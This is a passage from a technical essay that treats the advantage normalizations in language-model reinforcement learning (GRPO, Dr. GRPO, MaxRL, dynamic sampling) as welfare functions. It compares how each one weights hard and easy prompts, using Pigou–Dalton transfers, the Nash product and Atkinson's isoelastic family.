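In the best-known criticism of the division, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that it introduces a "question-level difficulty bias" because questions that are too easy or too hard have low standard deviations and so get higher weights. They accepted that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but pointed out that it is usually done across a whole batch, with the same divisor for every question, whereas GRPO's divisor varies by question. Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and a division by answer length.

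Their mathematical argument derives the gradient of the expected reward, averaged over questions. The standard deviation does not appear in that gradient, so they conclude that GRPO should not divide by it. This is correct if the average is the right target. But the sum that Davis and Recht derived for finite groups shows that GRPO's update, though a biased estimate of that average's gradient, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of another function of the pass rate. That function approaches the arcsine as groups grow.

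So calling this weighting a "bias" assumes that the utilitarian sum is the neutral standard. Someone who wanted to give hard prompts priority could equally accuse Dr. GRPO of a bias towards prompts that are easy to improve. Bay and Yearick describe dividing by the standard deviation as a modelling choice, to be judged by whether the goal of training is average accuracy, pressure on hard prompts or efficient use of computing power. A prioritarian would accept the criticism only as it applies to easy prompts, since prioritarians want extra weight on hard ones.

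Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the lead of evenly split prompts over nearly decided ones but does not reverse it. Later versions of the criticism sometimes get the size of this effect wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, claims that the small standard deviation of a group split 7–1 inflates its advantages, so that nearly decided prompts dominate and evenly split ones hardly count. In such a group, the odd answer out has an advantage of size 2.65, but the other seven have only 0.38 each, and the average size is 0.66. In a 4–4 group, every answer has an advantage of size 1. By the group-standard-deviation identity, the 4–4 group pushes about 1.5 times as hard as the 7–1 group after the division, compared with about 2.3 times before it.

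There is little direct evidence that the extra weight does harm. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and the main benefit they reported from Dr. GRPO was much shorter incorrect answers. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Since the division by length directly affects how long answers get, this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

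Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of the normalization. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, cites the charge and compares dividing by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of each minibatch (the set of answers behind one update), and not dividing at all. It found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of answer length. Mistral chose the minibatch version, which keeps the weights utilitarian among prompts in the same minibatch because they share a divisor.

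*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) did find that removing the division raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's scores for expressing its uncertainty faithfully, by 0.06 on average. This was one model on an unusual task, so I would not infer much from it about maths or code.

DeepSeek has since dropped the division by the standard deviation. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published eleven months after the R1 report, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The report presents this formula as a review of GRPO rather than as a change, and it keeps the division by answer length that Dr. GRPO removes. Under binary rewards, the name GRPO therefore now covers two different welfare functions, and readers have to check the formula to know which one a developer used.

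### The Pigou–Dalton test

The Pigou–Dalton principle gives a more precise way to judge the two objectives. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, describes the transfers it covers as "non-leaky" (nothing is lost in the transfer) and "non-rank-switching" (the worse-off person does not end up ahead).

If two prompts have pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5, moving 0.2 from the second to the first leaves both at 0.3. If they start at 0.5 and 0.9, the same transfer leaves both at 0.7. Both transfers meet Adler's conditions, so under the principle neither should lower the total. The table gives the totals for three objectives, including the log-odds, which result from dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

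| Divisor | Objective | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 2.21 | 2.32 | 4.07 | 3.96 |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | −2.20 | −1.69 | 2.20 | 1.69 |

The mean-centred scheme satisfies the non-strict version of the principle but not the strict one, because neither transfer changes the scheme's total. The first transfer raises the arcsine objective and the second lowers it, so the objective fails both versions.

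The reason is the shape of the curve. The marginal weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ falls until $p = 0.5$ and rises from there on, which makes the objective concave in the lower half and convex in the upper half. Economists measure curvature of this kind by relative inequality aversion, the percentage by which the marginal weight falls when the individual's level rises by 1%. For the arcsine objective it is

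$$-\frac{p\,h''(p)}{h'(p)} = \frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}$$

At pass rates near zero this is about 0.5, the same as for the square root and too low to justify moving Parfit's family to the city. It drops to 0.33 at a pass rate of 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. At pass rates above 0.5 it is negative, reaching −1 at 0.75 and −4 at 0.9, so gains to the better-off prompt count for more.

The weights are also symmetric around 0.5. As a result, making two prompts' pass rates more equal while keeping their sum fixed raises the objective if the sum is less than 1 and lowers it if the sum is more than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the objective doesn't change, so a model with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 scores $\pi$, the same as a model that passes each prompt half the time.

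That case is close to what happens in practice. *MCPO* reports that most of its training prompts had either very low or very high accuracy. On data like these, GRPO gives both clusters more weight than the prompts in between, but gives the hard cluster no more weight than the easy one. As training raises pass rates, more pairs of prompts have pass rates that add up to more than 1, and GRPO increasingly gives more weight to the better-off prompt, the one with the higher pass rate.

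Small groups weaken this pattern but do not remove it. With eight answers per prompt, the exact marginal weight is still lowest at 0.5, where it is 1.86, and rises to at most 2.65 at either end. The objective therefore still changes from concave to convex at 0.5.

Dividing by the variance strengthens the pattern. The relative inequality aversion of the log-odds is $(1-2p)/(1-p)$, twice that of the arcsine. It is about 1 when $p$ is near zero, as for the logarithm, and −8 at $p = 0.9$. The weights give hard prompts more priority than GRPO does, and above $p = 0.5$ they also favor the better-off prompts more strongly.

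*DisCO* in effect includes a test of this version. Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters after removing the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ from GRPO's update, which gives every mixed prompt the same gradient mass and so amounts to dividing by the variance. The share of questions with a pass rate of 100% rose faster than under GRPO, and the share at zero fell further, as one would expect from an objective that weights both ends heavily. But these shares do not show what happened to the questions in between, which the variance divisor weights least.

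The extra weight at the top may be defensible. Li and colleagues argue that training should keep improving the model on a question with a pass rate of 0.9 because it still makes mistakes. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the failures, which may matter more than going from 0.50 to 0.55 to someone who must rely on the answers without checking them. If so, the convex half of the curve would reflect how much people benefit from reliability, and it could be compatible with a concern for the worse off. However, the arcsine curve comes from the statistics of sampling, so any match with people's need for reliable answers would be a coincidence.

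A pass rate is a chance of getting something good, not a level of well-being, so there is also a question about whether the Pigou–Dalton principle should apply to it. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, defends a version that applies to chances. On this version, if two people differ only in their risk of dying, raising the survival chance of the one at greater risk does more good than raising the other's. Applied to prompts, this would favour raising a pass rate of 0.5 over raising one of 0.9 by the same amount. The mean-centred scheme treats the two gains as equally good. The standard-deviation scheme gives the gain at 0.9 a weight of 3.3 and the gain at 0.5 a weight of 2, so it ranks them in the opposite order to Stefánsson's principle.

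Stefánsson adds that standard prioritarianism cannot account for the principle, because it looks at how people actually end up and not at the chances they had. Binary rewards make this easy to see. Suppose that each prompt gets one answer and that a right answer leads to the same well-being $u_1$ on every prompt, and a wrong one to $u_0$. The expected value of a prioritarian sum is then the total over prompts of

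$$p\,g(u_1) + (1-p)\,g(u_0)$$

This is linear in $p$, however sharply $g$ curves. A prioritarian who cares only about outcomes would therefore rank models by their average pass rate, as a utilitarian would. Justifying an objective that curves in $p$ requires either holding that the distribution of chances matters in itself or dropping the assumption that each prompt gets a single answer worth the same on every prompt.

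## Dividing by the mean, and power means of success

Unlike dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by the group's mean reward gives harder prompts priority over easier ones at every pass rate. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, this division comes from choosing to average over only the correct answers.

### Averaging over the correct answers

Plain REINFORCE adds up the directions that make each correct answer more likely and divides the sum by the group size $G$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers, $k$:

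$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The result is the average direction for a correct answer. A group with one correct answer in eight contributes the full average under MaxRL, but only an eighth of it under REINFORCE.

With a baseline of zero, only correct answers count in the policy-gradient identity, and they turn up with probability $p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,y \text{ correct}\big]$$

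Dividing both sides by $p$ shows that the average direction for a correct answer is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$, the objective found earlier for large groups.

To reduce noise, MaxRL also subtracts the average direction over the group's answers. The advantage of answer $i$ becomes $r_i/\bar r - 1$, which equals $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$, the formula in the opening example.

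The logarithm also has an expansion in terms of repeated attempts:

$$\log p = -\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^m}{m}$$

Here $(1-p)^m$ is the probability that $m$ independent attempts all fail, or one minus pass@m. Raising $\log p$ therefore means raising pass@m for every number of attempts at once, with a weight of $1/m$ on each. The slope of pass@m is $m(1-p)^{m-1}$, so the marginal weights add up as

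$$\frac{1}{p} = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots$$

The first term is the weight that average accuracy gives to every prompt, which is why *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The approximation is poor for hard prompts. The first term supplies half of the total weight of 2 at a pass rate of 0.5, but only a twentieth of the total weight of 20 at a pass rate of 0.05. The rest comes from the chance of succeeding at least once in two or more attempts.

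This expansion gives a utilitarian a reason to accept a curved objective. For someone who can draw several answers and recognize a right one, the chance of success is pass@m, not $p$. A utilitarian who did not know how many attempts people would make could add up the pass@m values, each weighted by the probability of that number of attempts. If $m$ has no limit, weights of $1/m$ have an infinite sum and cannot be probabilities. But a finite group cuts the series short, and with eight answers per prompt MaxRL keeps the first seven terms. Rescaled to sum to 1, those weights fit a population in which 39% of people make a single attempt and 5.5% make seven. The argument holds only if people, or their software, can tell right answers from wrong ones.

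The paper argues that maximum likelihood is the principled choice because supervised learning already uses it for labels that are right or wrong. The logarithm is useful in supervised learning because, when labels vary, the model that maximizes it predicts their true frequencies. A maths problem with one right answer has no such frequencies to match. On a set of such problems, $\log p$ and average accuracy both reach their maximum when the model solves everything, and they can rank models differently only when those models still fail on some prompts. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how failures should be distributed across prompts.

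### The Nash product

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so maximizing the average of $\log p$ is the same as maximizing the product of all the pass rates. If the model gives one independent answer to each prompt, this product is the probability that it gets every prompt right.

Welfare economists call it the Nash product. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers should settle on the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. Here, a pass rate of zero corresponds to having no deal.

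Under the Nash product, equal proportional gains count equally. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, and so does going from 0.4 to 0.8, although a utilitarian would count the second gain as 40 times as large. The product passes the strict Pigou–Dalton test across the whole range. Moving two prompts from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.7 each raises the product from 0.45 to 0.49, whereas the same transfer lowers the arcsine objective.

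The product is zero for any model that never solves some prompt, so it cannot rank two such models, even if one is far better on the other prompts. Training avoids this problem because it uses only slopes, which finite groups keep bounded.

### Inequality aversion as a setting

MaxRL and the mean-centred scheme are two points on a scale. If the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\bar r^{\,\eta}}$$

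then $\eta = 0$ gives the mean-centred scheme and $\eta = 1$ gives MaxRL. In large groups the marginal weight is $p^{-\eta}$, and its integral is

$$h_\eta(p) = \frac{p^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} \quad (\eta \neq 1), \qquad h_1(p) = \log p$$

Economists call this function isoelastic because its relative inequality aversion is $\eta$ at every pass rate. Anthony Atkinson based a measure of income inequality on it in 1970.

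Atkinson's measure uses the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Applied to prompts, it is a pass rate:

$$p_{\text{ede}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_x p_x^{\,1-\eta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

This formula is the power mean of order $1-\eta$, which becomes the geometric mean at $\eta = 1$. Welfare increases with the power mean, so choosing $\eta$ means choosing which power mean of the pass rates to maximize. Atkinson's index is the fraction by which the equally distributed equivalent falls short of the ordinary average.

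Take a model with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 on two prompts:

| $\eta$ | Kind of average | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index | Weight at 0.1 ÷ weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Power mean of order 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.64 | 81 |
| Towards infinity | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 | Grows without limit |

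At $\eta = 1$, a model that solved both prompts 30% of the time would be as good as this one, despite giving 40% fewer correct answers. As $\eta$ grows, the better-off prompt matters less, and in the limit only the pass rate of 0.1 counts, which is maximin.

As a rough guide to scale, Parfit's family would move to the city only if $\eta$ were at least about 1.9. MaxRL's $\eta$ is lower, so they would stay in the suburb, even though that setting looks radical compared with average accuracy.

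Economists like the isoelastic function partly because multiplying every income by the same number never changes its rankings, so it doesn't matter whether incomes are counted in dollars or cents. This reason does not apply to pass rates, which have no units to convert and cannot exceed 1. The function also does not reflect the extra value that reliability may have when pass rates are near 1. For any moderate $\eta$, it assigns a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 a value only slightly above 0.01, which is the value average accuracy assigns it.

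GRPO's weighting resembles that of the isoelastic function with $\eta = 0.5$ only for hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.1, GRPO's large-group weight is 3.33 and the isoelastic weight is 3.16. At 0.9, GRPO's weight is still 3.33, but the isoelastic weight is 1.05.

Power means also appear within a single prompt. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) takes a geometric average over reward levels when rewards are graded, and other methods take power means over the tokens of one answer.

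### The same family under other names

Machine-learning researchers have published several members of this family since 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to fairness.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the wording closest to economics. It criticizes the standard objective for valuing all prompts equally, and recommends a concave function of the pass rate because it assigns "higher marginal utility" to improvements on hard prompts. Its examples are $\log p$ and $p^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-\eta$, and it singles out the square root. The paper defends this approach on learning grounds, arguing that solving a prompt the model usually fails provides more information than solving an easy one again.

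They also point out that multiplying the gradient cannot help a hard prompt if its group contains no correct answer. Xiong and colleagues therefore apply some of the weight through sampling. One version of their method aims at $\log p$ by drawing a number of answers proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$ and multiplying the advantage by another $1/\sqrt{p}$. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of a concave objective, because the version with the highest average score on all four models also keeps sampling until it has enough wrong answers. They liken this to GRPO's emphasis on pass rates near both 0 and 1.

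Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, arrive at the isoelastic function through the Tsallis logarithm, a generalization of the logarithm from statistical physics. Their parameter $q$ is the same as $\eta$, but restricted to values from 0 to 1. They prove that, for a given average success probability, the loss is lowest when every example has that probability. They call the extra loss from unequal probabilities a dispersion penalty, which is equivalent to inequality aversion.

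Their main interest is in how fast a model can improve from a success probability close to zero. Suppose training follows the gradient continuously. The pass rate then grows at a speed of

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^{-q}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\, p\rVert^2 = p^{2-q}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log p\rVert^2$$

If the last factor stays roughly constant, the time needed to move away from a starting probability $p_0$ is proportional to $1/p_0$ at $q = 0$ but only to $\log(1/p_0)$ at $q = 1$. Starting from one in a million, this takes about a million units of time at $q = 0$, 2,000 at $q = 0.5$, and 14 at $q = 1$.

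Lin and Ie tested this on question-answering tasks without telling the models what the task was or how to format an answer. A Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters still scored zero on all three benchmarks after training with $q$ at 0.5 or below. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports, it scored 30.5% with $q = 0.75$ and 21.9% with $q = 1$. The threshold depends on the model, and a version with eight billion parameters escaped this failure at 0.85 but not at 0.75. The method used the probability that the model assigned to the reference answer after each sampled chain of reasoning, so it could learn from unlikely answers even when the model never produced them.

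A utilitarian could welcome this kind of priority. With $q = 0$ the models stayed at zero, so giving unlikely successes more weight also raised average accuracy. In such a case, someone could choose the weights just to speed up learning, without taking any view on how success should be distributed.

The setting goes beyond 1 in the work of Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, who writes the weight as $p^{-\gamma}$ and derives a version that is exact for finite groups. It also extends MaxRL's expansion into pass@m terms:

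| $\eta$ (Zheng's $\gamma$) | Weight on pass@1 | On pass@2 | On pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More aversion to inequality between prompts is thus equivalent to more weight on what the model can do in many attempts. At $\eta = 2$, succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts counts as much as succeeding in a single attempt.

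Groups with few successes produce weaker updates than groups with many when $\eta < 1$, but stronger updates when $\eta > 1$, so above 1 the strongest updates are based on the fewest correct answers. For example, in a group with one correct answer out of eight, Zheng's version multiplies the average direction for a correct answer by 1/8 at $\gamma = 0$, by 1 at $\gamma = 1$ and by 4.5 at $\gamma = 2$.

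Zheng argues that no value of $\gamma$ is best in general, because the best choice depends on how one evaluates the model, how readily each prompt responds to training and how noisy the estimates are. The argument is theoretical and compares settings by how much they improve a chosen metric over a step of fixed length, assuming that prompts do not interfere with one another. If we ignore noise, this gain is largest when the training weights are proportional to the metric's marginal weights, so the best value is $\gamma = 0$ for average accuracy and $\gamma = 1$ for the average logarithm. Under these assumptions, favouring hard prompts is never the fastest way to raise average accuracy over one step. Anyone who recommends it for that purpose has to show that it helps in later steps, as it did in Lin and Ie's experiments.

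### Priority that stays finite

For any positive $\eta$, the marginal weight grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero. Two other kinds of objective also give hard prompts more weight, but only up to a fixed maximum.

One is pass@k itself. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives its marginal weight as $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is at most $k$. The paper explains that the weight falls as the pass rate $p$ rises because making correct answers still more likely uses up probability that could go to exploring alternatives. For example, a model with a pass rate of 0.5 already succeeds at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

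The other is the Power $\alpha$ advantage of Decugis and colleagues, which has a marginal weight of $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$. Its objective is $(1-(1-p)^\alpha)/\alpha$. This is the pass@k formula with $\alpha$ in place of $k$, divided by $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ need not be a whole number. For $\alpha$ above 1, the weight falls from 1 at a pass rate of 0 to 0 at a pass rate of 1.

The families differ most in the pass rates at which they favour the worse-off prompt. The table compares their large-group weights at two pairs of pass rates.

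| Objective | Weight at 0.01 ÷ weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.1 ÷ weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoelastic, $\eta = 0.5$ | 3.2 | 3 |
| GRPO (arcsine) | 3.0 | 1 |
| MaxRL ($\log p$) | 10 | 9 |
| Power $\alpha$, $\alpha = 2$ | 1.1 | 9 |
| Pass@8 | 1.9 | 4.8 million |

MaxRL and Power $\alpha$ with $\alpha = 2$ give exactly the same result for the second pair. But Power $\alpha$ gives a hard prompt and a nearly hopeless one almost the same weight, whereas MaxRL gives the nearly hopeless one ten times the weight of the hard one.

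The relative inequality aversion of pass@k is $(k-1)p/(1-p)$, which is close to zero for the hardest prompts and very large for easy ones. This is closer to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough, than to prioritarianism. Once a prompt is likely to succeed within $k$ attempts, further gains barely change the objective, and neither do losses that leave it above that level. If a prompt's pass rate falls from 1 to 0.9, its pass@8 falls by only $10^{-8}$, while its value under the isoelastic objectives falls by at least 0.1, because their weights are never below 1.

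### How much priority is too much

Estimates for hard prompts are noisy because they rest on very few correct answers. With eight answers per prompt and a pass rate of 0.05, about five in six of the groups that contain any correct answer contain just one, and that one may be correct only through an accident of wording. Dividing by the mean increases this noise's share of the update that all prompts have in common, though it doesn't create the noise. By Zheng's variance formula, the problem grows with $\gamma$, fastest at low pass rates.

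The usual reply is to draw more samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the noise in MaxRL's updates, relative to their signal, falls as groups get larger, as it does for GRPO and RLOO. This shows that the remedy works for those with enough compute, but not that MaxRL is as steady as GRPO and RLOO at the usual group size of 8 or 16 answers.

Wrong labels are a more serious difficulty, because a welfare function over prompts treats a mislabeled prompt the same as one the model serves badly. Suppose that four in five copies of a question are labeled with the right answer and the rest with the same wrong answer. The model cannot match every label, and an inequality-averse objective keeps the probability of the wrong answer above zero. Lin and Ie prove that the optimal answer probabilities are proportional to the label frequencies raised to the power $1/q$. At $q = 1$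 the ideal model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, at $q = 0.5$ about 6%, and at $q = 0$ never.

They also tested this by replacing 20% of the answers in FinQA's training data with answers to other questions. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 21.9% to 15.6% at $q = 1$, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% at $q = 0.75$. Three of these four figures come from single training runs, though majority voting and best-of-16 scores showed the same pattern. The result supports a moderate setting over a full logarithm, at least where labels are unreliable. The alternative is to clean the labels, and $\eta$ could then be chosen without allowing for label noise.

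A prompt that the model cannot solve at all produces no correct answers and therefore no gradient, whatever its weight. In welfare economics, by contrast, a strongly prioritarian planner may spend heavily on someone who can barely benefit. The scheme causes problems on prompts that the model almost never solves, where it occasionally guesses the answer by faulty reasoning and the scheme multiplies the reward for the guess.

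Decugis and colleagues expect this to get worse during training, because noisy or unreachable prompts make up a growing share of those still unsolved. They recommend concentrating on moderately hard prompts, or shifting the focus as the model improves, as FADE does. On a coding benchmark, the best pass@100 came from advantages whose gradient mass peaked at pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4. For the isoelastic family in large groups, the gradient mass is $p^{1-\eta}(1-p)$, which peaks at $(1-\eta)/(2-\eta)$ for $\eta$ below 1. A peak in that range corresponds to an $\eta$ between about one third and two thirds. They did not test those settings, so this only suggests that the useful amount of priority may be well below MaxRL's.

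Finally, easier prompts may pay for the harder ones. Suppose that a change to the model raises one prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.06. The gain would justify letting another prompt fall from 0.95 to the following levels, and no further:

| $\eta$ | Lowest acceptable pass rate for the easier prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.23 |

A committed prioritarian might accept the third row. The fourth is hard to defend for anyone who has to use the model, and it shows how quickly the family moves from favoring hard prompts to something near maximin. As the easier prompt's pass rate falls, its weight rises, which is a partial safeguard because each further loss needs a larger gain elsewhere to offset it.

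It is unclear how often such exchanges arise in training. Decugis and colleagues cite a study by Barakat and others which found that prompts of different difficulty pull a shared model in conflicting directions. But in their own training on software-engineering tasks, average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks the model had never trained on, and from 0.44 to 0.74 on tasks it had. Most of the improvement in that run was therefore shared between prompts, so less of it depended on how the prompts were weighted.

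## Prompts on which every sampled answer fails or succeeds

All three schemes need at least one correct and one incorrect answer in a group before they can push on a prompt. A prompt with pass rate $p$ produces $G$ correct answers out of $G$ with probability $p^G$ and $G$ incorrect ones with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, the probability that all fail or all succeed is under 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, 66% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.01. The hardest prompts have the highest weights when the divisor is the standard deviation or the mean, yet in most steps they contribute nothing. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99 also contributes nothing 92% of the time, but the model hardly needs further training on it.

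### How common silent groups are

Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math prompts would produce all failures or all successes with eight answers per group, and 17% would with 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded answers gave 43%. The 11.2% of problems that the model solved in none or all of its 64 attempts would have uniform results at any group size.

That last figure treats the recorded solve rates as exact. But a problem with a true pass rate of 0.01 fails all 64 attempts about 53% of the time, so some of the "never solved" problems are probably just very hard. Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 26.5% of a set of maths prompts correctly in one attempt but solved 81.3% at least once in 256. They conclude that the lack of a training signal is often a result of drawing too few answers.

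The share of silent groups also changes during training. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are very common early on, when the model is weak, and all-correct groups become more common later. In two training runs reported in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon et al., 2025), silent groups made up about 30% to 99% of each batch.

A group of answers that all fail or all succeed can still affect the model if the training code penalizes drift from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems for which 512 sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The advantages vanished and the drift penalty dominated the update, so these problems mainly kept the model close to where it started.

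### What small groups leave of the priority

Under the mean-centred scheme, silent groups make the updates noisier but don't reduce a hard prompt's weight or change the objective. With silent groups counted as zeros, the average push is $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$ at every pass rate, because the occasional mixed group makes up for them. At a pass rate of 0.01 with eight answers, the average push is 0.0087, while the push from a group with one correct answer is 0.109.

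The other two schemes do lose priority. As $p$ approaches zero, the other answers in a group are almost certainly all wrong, so the finite-group weight approaches the difference between the advantages a correct and an incorrect answer would receive when all the others are wrong.

Under the standard-deviation scheme, a lone correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and an incorrect answer in an all-wrong group has an advantage of zero. The weight on a never-solved prompt is therefore $\sqrt{G-1}$, which for eight answers is the earlier limit of 2.65.

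For the mean-divided scheme, a lone correct answer has an advantage of $G-1$. The other half of the gap depends on the baseline. If the program subtracts the average direction in all-wrong groups too, each incorrect answer there gets an advantage of −1 and the cap is $G$. If the program skips all-wrong groups, the cap is $G-1$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* derives both results and uses the second version, because it is simpler and worked better in practice. In either case the marginal weight is

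$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

with $T$ equal to the cap.

The caps remove most of the distinction between hard prompts and nearly hopeless ones. The table shows how much more a gain counts at a pass rate of 0.01 than at 0.1.

| Scheme | Large groups | 64 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard-deviation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean-divided | 10 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

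An engineer who chooses MaxRL because it gives strong priority to the worst-off prompts, but samples only eight answers per prompt to save compute, gets very little of that priority among the hardest prompts.

Bay and Yearick's group-size rule says how many answers GRPO needs. GRPO's push is proportional to the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu = k/G$. This function curves downwards, so random variation in $\mu$ lowers its average. Since $\mu$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/G$, a second-order expansion gives

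$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\right)$$

Keeping the loss below a fraction $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ answers. For a loss of 5%, this rule gives 10 answers at a pass rate of 0.5 and 53 at 0.05. The exact figures given earlier are higher, at 11 and 69, because the expansion underestimates the effect of groups whose answers all fail or all succeed when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. For a loss of 1%, the exact figures are 51 and 273. A single group size for all prompts therefore uses more answers than needed at pass rates near 0.5 or too few at pass rates near 0 or 1.

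### Weight without help

Even an uncapped weight would do little for the hardest prompts, because it only determines how much a gain counts if it happens. In the model with one log-odds parameter per prompt, a step raises the pass rate by an amount proportional to $w(p)\,p^2(1-p)^2$. With MaxRL and eight answers, a prompt at 0.01 gains about 0.5% as much per step as a prompt at 0.5, and with unlimited answers it would gain 8% as much.

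Sorting prompts by whether their sampled answers are all correct, mixed or all wrong resembles triage, in which medics sort casualties into those who will recover anyway, those whom treatment can save and those beyond help, and treat the second category first. But medics examine their patients, whereas this sorting relies on a few sampled answers. In groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, which training could well improve, gets only wrong answers about two times in three. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would have only a 15% chance of getting any correct answer in 20 such groups.

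A group in which every sampled answer is wrong looks the same whether the prompt's pass rate is 0.05 or 0.0001. The headcount ratio, a common measure of poverty, has the same limitation. It is the share of people below a poverty line, so it treats someone one euro below the line the same as someone with nothing. Amartya Sen criticized it in 1976 for ignoring the depth of poverty. Officials judged by the headcount also have a reason to help people just below the line, since they are the cheapest to lift above it.

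The capped weights are closer to the poverty gap, which adds up how far each poor person falls below the poverty line. An extra euro counts the same in this measure for everyone who stays below the line, however poor they are. MaxRL's weight with eight answers also barely changes among the hardest prompts, from 6.98 at a pass rate of 0.001 to 6.79 at 0.01. Under $\log p$, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would have ten times the weight of one at 0.01.

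### Replacing the prompt or sampling it again

The best-known way to handle groups whose answers all get the same reward is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The method samples 16 answers to each prompt, discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all fail or all succeed, does not lower the weight of hard prompts relative to other prompts. Let $m(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ be the chance of a mixed group. A prompt's chance of entering the batch is proportional to $m(p)$. Once it enters, its average contribution is its ordinary average divided by $m(p)$, because the groups that contribute zero have been removed. The two factors cancel, so replacement scales up every prompt's contribution equally, much as a higher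 learning rate would. Xiong and colleagues object that a model never learns to solve prompts that the program systematically discards. Their objection is stronger against the extra computing, which goes to other prompts when it could have gone to further attempts at the hard ones.

Another policy is to resample each prompt until it produces a mixed group. Every prompt then enters the batch, and its marginal weight is divided by $m(p)$. For GRPO with eight answers, the weight rises from 2.6 to about 34 at a pass rate of 0.01 and also reaches 34 at 0.99, but stays near 1.9 at 0.5. Even Dr. GRPO becomes non-utilitarian under this policy, with a weight about 13 times as high at 0.01 as at 0.5. The policy also requires much more sampling, since a prompt at 0.01 needs about 13 groups, or 104 answers, to produce one mixed group.

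Bay and Yearick simulate this second policy under the name DAPO. It improved performance on the hardest quarter of prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO did, but used 3.5 times as many samples. The original DAPO instead replaces prompts whose sampled answers all fail or all succeed, so the result is weak evidence of how it treats hard prompts.

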